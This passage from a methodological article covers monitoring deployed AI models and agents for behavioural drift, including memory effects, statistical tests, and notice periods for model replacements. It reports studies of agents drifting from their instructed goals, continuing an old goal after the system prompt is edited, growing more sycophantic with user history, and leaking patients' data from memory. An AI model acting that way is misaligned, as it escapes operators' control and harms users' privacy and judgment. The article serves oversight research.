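GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but by less than before. The gap in investment fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks later, in October 2026, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations. The extra investment for founders with French names had also fallen, from 0.30 to zero.

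A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). But when Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the independent units and corrected for nine tests, no single effect was significant. The *p*-value for the French names, for example, rose from 0.015 to 0.131. The evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence about any single effect, as is common with strict thresholds.

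The cause is unknown because the 2025 responses aren't labelled with the model that produced them, and OpenAI could have changed either the model or the way it ran. Facchini also repeated each test only once, five weeks later, so the ordinary variation between runs is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in those five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same, and Facchini can't tell whether that was a lasting change or noise.

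The replacement models had the same bias in different forms. Among founders who received funding, the gap in amounts between those from elite universities and those from other universities fell from €30,435 with the old DeepSeek model to €9,403 with its successor. But the gap in the share of founders who received any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A repeat test that measured only the amounts funded founders received would have made the bias appear to shrink.

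Providers' notice periods leave little time to prepare for such replacements:

| Provider | Stated notice for established models | What happened to the model from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, shutdown due on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice, retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice, shut down on 1 June 2026 |
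| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn on 14 May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral gave less notice than they had promised in their policies, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

### When to test again

The researcher should always re-test when the model changes. If the provider announces a replacement, the researcher should run the full query set on the old and new models on the same day, while both are available. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models. For the other three pairs, the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with the effects of everything else that changed over the year.

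Some model replacements are easy to miss. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed this in its changelog. A monitor should check changelogs automatically and also run a cheap general test. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their near-tied prompts would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average. If such a test raises an alarm, the monitor can then run the full query set.

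The researcher should also test again after an external event, and plan that test separately from the weekly ones. For example, half of a 5 per cent false-alarm allowance could go to comparing the agent's behaviour before and after an election, and the other half to the 52 weekly tests. The election test would have a threshold of 0.025, which raises its minimum detectable drift by only about 10 per cent. Dividing the allowance equally among all 53 tests would make the election test, the most important one, much less sensitive. A test after an unexpected event, such as an epidemic, can use the reserved half if no other test has used it.

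Regular tests are still needed to catch changes that nobody announces. If a fault lasts three days and the monitor runs once a week, the chance that a run falls within it is 3/7, or 43 per cent. For a 16-hour fault like Grok's, the chance is about 10 per cent with weekly runs and 67 per cent with daily ones. These figures are upper limits, because a test run during the fault may still miss it. If the monitor's judge model changes, the researcher should rescore the saved answers first.

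Official guidance does not settle how often to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists baselines and thresholds for action among the gaps in current practice, and the best monitoring frequency among the open questions.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems throughout the systems' lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model behind such a system.

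Re-testing only at fixed intervals can leave people relying on an outdated result. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and employers can rely on each audit for up to a year. If an auditor had tested a tool based on GPT-4.1 the day before OpenAI announced the model's shutdown, the audit would remain valid for about nine months after the model was gone.

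## Extending the monitoring to agents that remember, converse and act

The tests described so far assume that an agent's answers are independent draws from *P*(*q*). A stateful agent has a separate distribution for each history, where a history is everything from earlier turns, sessions or actions that can affect the next answer. Let *P*(*x* | *q*, *h*) be the probability that the agent gives answer *x* to question *q* after history *h*.

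### Two ways the average can change

A monitor that questions many users' agents sees only an average over the histories that occur:

observed rate of *x* = sum over all *h* of (share of users with history *h*) × *P*(*x* | *q*, *h*)

This average can change because the agent starts treating the same history differently, or because the mix of histories changes. For example, a hypothetical agent might recommend a candidate in 20 per cent of its answers to users with no political conversations in its memory, and in 60 per cent of its answers to users with some. If 40 per cent of users have such conversations in memory, the observed rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60, or 36 per cent. If an election then gets more people talking about politics and that share rises to 50 per cent, the observed rate becomes 40 per cent, although the agent treats each kind of user as before.

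Users as a group do get more recommendations, so an alarm would be correct, but a report that the provider had loosened its rules would be wrong. The two kinds of change can also cancel each other out. If the rate for users with political memories had fallen from 60 to 52 per cent at the same time, the observed rate would have stayed at 36 per cent.

When the mix of users and the agent's behaviour both push the observed rate in the same direction, their effects can't always be separated completely. Suppose the share of users with political memories rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the agent's rate for them rises from 60 to 70 per cent, while its rate for other users stays at 20 per cent. The observed rate then rises from 36 to 45 per cent. The agent's new behaviour accounts for 4 of those 9 points if calculated with the old mix of users and 5 if calculated with the new mix, so a report should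 give both figures.

What counts as a change in the agent also depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its history. As *Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains, a memory system extracts short snippets from past conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt. If a provider changes the retrieval step, users' past conversations stay the same but the model receives different snippets. It makes sense for an outsider to treat the past conversations as the history and the whole memory system as part of the agent.

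A further problem for monitors that watch real traffic is that the questions also change. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email agent work through 1,867 messages from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001. As the company approached collapse, it sent more email on more sensitive subjects. The agent's total number of violations, such as leaks of private information, rose over the period, but so did the total for an agent with no memory. These curves alone are weak evidence, since a running total can only rise, but they show why a researcher needs to test an agent without memory before attributing a rise in violations to memory.

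### How much a long conversation is worth

If the correlation between one turn of a conversation and the next is *r*, and it fades steadily with distance (*r*² for turns two apart, *r*³ for turns three apart), then *n* turns are worth about

*n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 turns are worth 100 × 0.4/1.6, or 25. The true standard error is then twice what a test for independent answers assumes, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent becomes about 33 per cent.

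The loss is greater if the correlation stays at 0.6 however far apart the turns are. The earlier formula for several answers from one user then applies, and 100 turns give less information than two independent answers.

Researchers rarely know which pattern applies, and estimates of *r* from short conversations are unreliable. It is safer to score each session as a whole, for instance by the share of replies that recommend a candidate, and to shuffle the date labels of whole sessions instead of single turns. The test then works without an estimate of *r*, provided there are enough sessions.

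If an agent carries memory from one session to the next, its sessions aren't independent, and the test should shuffle whole accounts rather than individual sessions. If the same people take part on both dates, the test should swap each person's two dates, as Bridgeford and Helm do in their group test. If agents constantly exchange information, the whole system may be the only independent unit. There is then nothing to shuffle, so the researcher has to compare the system with its own past.

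### Designs for agents with a history

Several designs can hold the history fixed or account for its effects. Researchers have tried some of them, but seldom to compare a commercial product's behaviour on two dates.

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the agent before each test | New sessions with memory off | Misses changes that appear only after a history | Demonstrated |
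| Copy a saved state and question the copies | Access to the memory, or a transcript to add to API requests | Saved histories become untypical of current users | Demonstrated on researchers' own agents and through APIs |
| Hold scripted or simulated conversations | A script, or a fixed model that plays the user | The conversation takes a different course on each date | Demonstrated |
| Match users with similar histories | Details of each user's history | Users differ in ways nobody recorded | Proposed |
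| Replay recorded tool results | A log of every tool call and its result | The log has no result for a new action | Proposed for monitoring |
| Compare sequences of actions | Logs of many complete runs | Complete runs are expensive | Demonstrated between test conditions, proposed for dates |
| Use a burn-in period | A long series before the event | The normal rate of change itself shifts | Demonstrated in a simulation |

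Resetting the agent takes the least effort and restores independence, at least approximately. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats for their tests on the chat site so that one conversation could not affect the next. But testing a reset agent shows only how it answers with no history, and two agents that behave identically without a history can behave very differently with one. Experiments with simulated stock trading, described below, give an example.

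### Questioning copies of a saved state

Copying the agent avoids this weakness. The researcher saves the agent's state after a given history, makes one copy for each question and discards each copy after it answers. The answers are independent draws from *P*(*x* | *q*, *h*) for that one history.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this design to test whether harmless memories make an agent less safe. They reset an office assistant, replayed the first part of a stream of emails, memos and forms to fill its memory, and put 40 fixed questions to a read-only copy. They repeated this after every 200 interactions. They also put each question to the same model without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from memory. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice copies details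 from one diabetic patient's records into a reply to another.

The rate of such violations generally rose as memory grew. On two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, it reached 30 to 50 per cent for memory systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at around 10 to 20 per cent for a system that favoured recent material. These systems received the same interactions, so a provider could change an agent's behaviour considerably by changing only its memory system.

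The rates don't apply to ordinary use because many of the questions had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend. The rate is also zero by definition when the memory is empty, so only the rise after the first few checkpoints is informative.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues then shuffled the order of the stored interactions. The upward trend remained, which suggests that the content of a history usually matters more than its order. But one system, which organises its memories in a tree, had far fewer violations after a full shuffle, so a researcher who writes histories for a monitor should keep their order fixed as well.

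An outsider usually can't copy the memory of a consumer account, but can add a saved conversation to an API request. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 people used a chatbot built for the study, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked several models for personal advice, with and without each person's history, and measured how often the models were too agreeable.

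A short profile of the user, of the kind a memory feature might store, increased this behaviour by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. In Llama 4 Scout, even an artificial conversation not taken from any of the users increased it by 15 per cent. A monitor that compares answers with and without a history should therefore include an unrelated history of similar length, to separate the effect of the history's content from the effect of having any history at all.

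A monitor could save a few dozen such histories, with the users' permission, and add the same ones to its questions on every date. Any change in the answers would come from the agent, because the histories stayed the same. If recruited users' own accounts showed a rise from 36 to 40 per cent over the same period while the answers with saved histories did not change, new histories would be the likely explanation. But the API may lack the product's memory system, and detecting a rise of 4 points with 80 per cent power would take about 2,300 independent users on each date.

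### Conversations as tests

A monitor can also create the history itself by holding a conversation. A fixed script keeps the user's messages the same on every date, which makes the results easy to compare. But the script may stop making sense if the agent replies unexpectedly. For example, the scripted user might write "Thanks, I'll vote for her, then" after the agent has declined to name anyone.

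A model that plays the user can respond to what the agent writes, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The disadvantage is that the agent's replies then shape its conversation history. If an updated agent is slightly more sceptical in its first reply, the simulated user may calm down, which may also make the rest of the conversation milder. The reversal the researchers found in GPT-5's behaviour through the API between August and October 2025 could include this kind of amplification. The reversal is still a real change in how conversations go, but its size is a poor guide to how much the model itself changed.

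A researcher can partly separate the two by saving the conversations from the first date. On the second date, the agent receives each conversation up to a certain turn and writes only the next reply. If those replies are nearly the same as before but full new conversations go very differently, a small change has grown from turn to turn.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that, on the chat site, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end. A total score would not have shown this difference, and a monitor that used only the opening question would have missed most of ChatGPT-5's referrals.

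Their 14 conversations for each version and access point contained 280 replies, but the researchers correctly based their margins of error on differences between conversations, which can be large. On the chat site, ChatGPT-5's score for escalating the user's story or emotions averaged 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. With 14 unrelated conversations on each date, the smallest detectable drift would be about 0.47, which is more than the average. Detecting a change of 0.28 would take about 39 conversations per date, although using the same openings on both dates should reduce that number.

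### How far a history can move an agent

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much earlier conversation and reading can change a model's answers. The researchers asked each model a question, gave it a task and then asked the question again. In one task, the model debated a moral or safety question with another model for ten rounds. In another, it read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure and answered survey questions about subjects such as gun control. The models also completed tasks with tools, where each choice implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

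| Model | Stated position after debate | Actions after debate | Stated position after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Some of these changes would have happened without the task, and a null test, with nothing between the two questions, would show how many. The two models in a debate had also disagreed on the safety questions, so at least one of them had plenty of room to move. After the models read a text, though, their stated positions tended to move towards its politics, which chance can't easily explain.

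A monitor for an agent that acts needs to test its actions directly, because questions alone can miss changes in behaviour. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed in 40 per cent of cases, but its stated position changed in only 25 per cent. In longer tests of persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

Ordinary use may have much smaller effects than these experiments, since few people debate a chatbot for ten rounds or have it read a political book before asking about an election. In the Princeton audit, for example, turning on ChatGPT's memory barely changed the political slant of its answers.

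### Matching users by history

Researchers who can't control users' histories can compare users whose histories are similar. In the invented example, the researcher would compare answers from before and after the election separately for users with and without political memories. The rates would stay at 60 per cent for users with political memories and 20 per cent for those without, which would rule out a change in how the agent treats either group. The researcher could also weight the later answers so that 40 per cent came from users with political memories, as in the first round, which would bring the overall rate back to 36 per cent.

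Nobody appears to have tested this design on a commercial agent, and it depends on choosing the right features to match. Another experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that matching histories on whether they mention the topic may not be enough. When given conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases, both with the full texts and with the 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question masked. This part of the study used only three texts and ten questions, but it suggests that the general tone of a long text can matter more than its statements on the topic.

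Memories about other subjects can also affect an answer. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on cases where a stored memory should not have affected the answer, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent. In cases where a memory could lead the model to reinforce a user's bias, the median was 97 per cent. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that an old belief in memory can influence an answer even when the user's current question doesn't mention it. Two users who have both discussed the election may therefore get different answers if they told the agent different things about other subjects.

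Asking the same people on both dates removes the effect of lasting differences between them, but their histories with the agent still grow between rounds. The researcher should therefore record how much each person used the agent during that time, and roughly for what.

### When the monitor's questions enter the memory

Monitoring can change an agent if the agent remembers the questions. In the invented example, the first round of questions about the election could leave political memories in accounts that had none. If this happened in half of those accounts, the share with political memories would rise from 40 to 70 per cent. The observed rate in the second round would then be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60, or 48 per cent, a rise of 12 points caused by the monitoring itself.

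Control questions might not reveal the problem. Questions about sweets would leave memories about sweets, which might not affect answers to other questions. The contrast between election and control questions could then look like an effect of the election.

Temporary chats and read-only copies prevent this, provided they really store nothing. If the study has to use ordinary accounts with memory on, the researcher can question each account only once and recruit new people for the second round. Another option is to recruit everyone at the start, question a random half in the first round, and question everyone in the second. Any difference beyond chance between the two halves' second-round answers is then an effect of having been asked before.

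Deleting the monitor's conversations afterwards may not remove every trace of them from the agent's memory, because a memory system also stores snippets extracted from conversations. An outsider can't easily check whether deleting a conversation also deletes its snippets.

### Agents that act in sequence

An agent that acts also changes its surroundings, and those changes become part of its history. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulation where an agent managed a fund's investments. Its instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while simulated news reports and emails pressed it towards another, such as cutting emissions. The researchers measured goal drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those of the same model without this pressure.

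All four models tested drifted to some extent. With a brief statement of the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. More forceful instructions reduced drift significantly in every model. With those instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

A monitor that copies this scoring needs a null test on an unchanged agent. The researchers set a score to zero whenever the agent followed its goal better than in the comparison run, before averaging the scores over 20 runs. Only chance differences in one direction therefore count, so even an unchanged agent would get a positive score. If the difference between two runs of an unchanged agent had a standard deviation of 0.10, its average score would be about 0.04. That is far too small to explain scores above 0.5, but it matters to anyone looking for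 a small change.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps under the same pressure. They then gave each newer model the history of a 30-step run in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal.

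A monitor that always began with a reset agent would have detected no difference between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B in this simulation. If a provider replaced one with the other, users starting a new task might notice nothing, but an agent halfway through a task that had already gone wrong might behave quite differently. A query set for agents should therefore include some saved runs that contain mistakes.

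The ten takeover runs for each model all continued the same run by GPT-4o mini, so they provide evidence about that history but little about other histories that contain drift. A researcher who wants to learn how often agents inherit drift in general would do better to use many different histories with one continuation each.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions during a run, editing the system prompt after 15 steps to switch from the profit goal to the emissions goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. When a provider edits its instructions, new sessions may therefore change at once while some long-running ones continue as before. A monitor that only starts new sessions would then overestimate how quickly users see the change.

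A monitor should record the state an agent leaves behind as well as its latest actions, because an agent's failure to act can matter as much as its actions. In a longer test, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. A count of new purchases would not have shown that they failed to sell.

### Replaying recorded results

Live websites and other tools change from day to day, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the agent or its surroundings. In principle, a researcher can record every tool result during one run and replay them to the agent later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that reproducing an agent's failures requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run, and that current testing frameworks offer little support for this.

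Replay works only while the agent repeats its recorded actions. Suppose the recorded agent searched for "Ohio polling hours". If the agent now searches for "when do polls close in Columbus", the recording has no result to return. Returning the old result anyway would test how the agent handles results that don't match its query. Even an unchanged agent will soon depart from the recording. If it repeats each action with a probability of 95 per cent, it will follow a 20-step recording to the end only 36 per cent of the time.

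The researcher can use the departures as data by noting the step at which each run first leaves the recording. If new runs leave it much earlier than runs of the unchanged agent did, the agent has probably changed. A simulator avoids the problem because it can respond to any action. Menon and colleagues could copy the first 30 steps and let the next model act freely because their stock market was simulated. A convincing simulation of the whole web would be much harder to build than one of a stock market.

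### Testing sequences of actions

Two sets of runs can end with the same result but reach it differently. For example, an agent that helps people vote might open an official election website in eight out of ten runs in both October and November. In October it usually does so at the second step, but in November it does so at the ninth, after reading several partisan sites. Comparing only how often the agent opens the official website would not reveal this change.

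*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tests separately whether an agent takes a certain action, in this case running a planted program, and when. To test whether it does, the researchers shuffle the condition labels of runs by the same model 10,000 times and compare the rates. To test when, they use a log-rank test, which medical researchers use to compare survival times. At each step, the test includes only runs in which the action hasn't happened yet. It compares the number of runs in each group where the action happens at that step with the number expected if the groups were alike, and adds up the differences over all steps. A run in which the action never happens counts until its last step.

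The study compares experimental conditions, but the same tests would also work for comparing dates. Each run counts as one unit, so the steps within a run can depend on one another. The runs themselves must still be independent, so each one needs a reset agent or its own copy of a saved state.

*AgentAssay* (2026) tests for more general changes. It summarises each run as a short list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, and tests for differences across all the numbers jointly. This is meant to get more information from each run, because runs are expensive. Testing an agent on fifty tasks with 100 runs each takes 5,000 runs every time. Four of the method's six types of test need only recorded runs. A monitor can use old recordings as its baseline, but it needs new runs to show how the agent behaves now.

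A researcher could also adapt the permutation test used for single answers. The distance between two runs could be the number of actions added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, so "search, open, answer" and "search, search, open, answer" would have a distance of one. The energy distance and the shuffling of date labels work as before, with runs in place of answers. This version is only a proposal, and a harmless extra search would count as much as an extra payment unless the researcher gave some actions more weight.

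When a test indicates a change, someone still has to find out what the agent did differently. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a tool for simulations with many agents, displays each agent's actions over time and traces their likely causes from the logs. It helps people inspect runs but doesn't test whether two sets of runs differ by more than chance.

### Allowing for normal change

An agent with a growing memory changes even when nothing unusual happens, so the null hypothesis of no change is false. The useful test is whether the agent changed faster around the event than it normally does. To estimate the normal rate, the researcher leaves out an initial period, called a burn-in, when the agent is still filling its memory and changing unusually fast, and measures the rate after that. Helm and colleagues used a burn-in before setting the limits of their control charts, though only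 in a simulation.

To check for an existing trend, the researcher can compare the change around the event with the changes over earlier periods of the same length. But the normal rate of change may slow as the agent's memory fills up. A forecast based on the early weeks would then predict too much change and could hide a real effect.

Comparing accounts of the same age avoids much of this problem. The researcher could open a new group of accounts every two weeks, send every account the same messages over its first two weeks, and then question it once. A group questioned just after the election would have had as much time to build up memories as a group questioned just before it, and neither would have seen the monitor's questions before. The memories could still differ, because the agent's replies to those messages might differ.

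This design is also only a proposal, and it would need many accounts. If each account always gave the same kind of answer, 20 accounts per date could detect only changes of about 44 percentage points or more in a behaviour that occurs half the time. Detecting an 11-point change, which the reduced design could do with 300 independent answers, would take more than 300 accounts per date.
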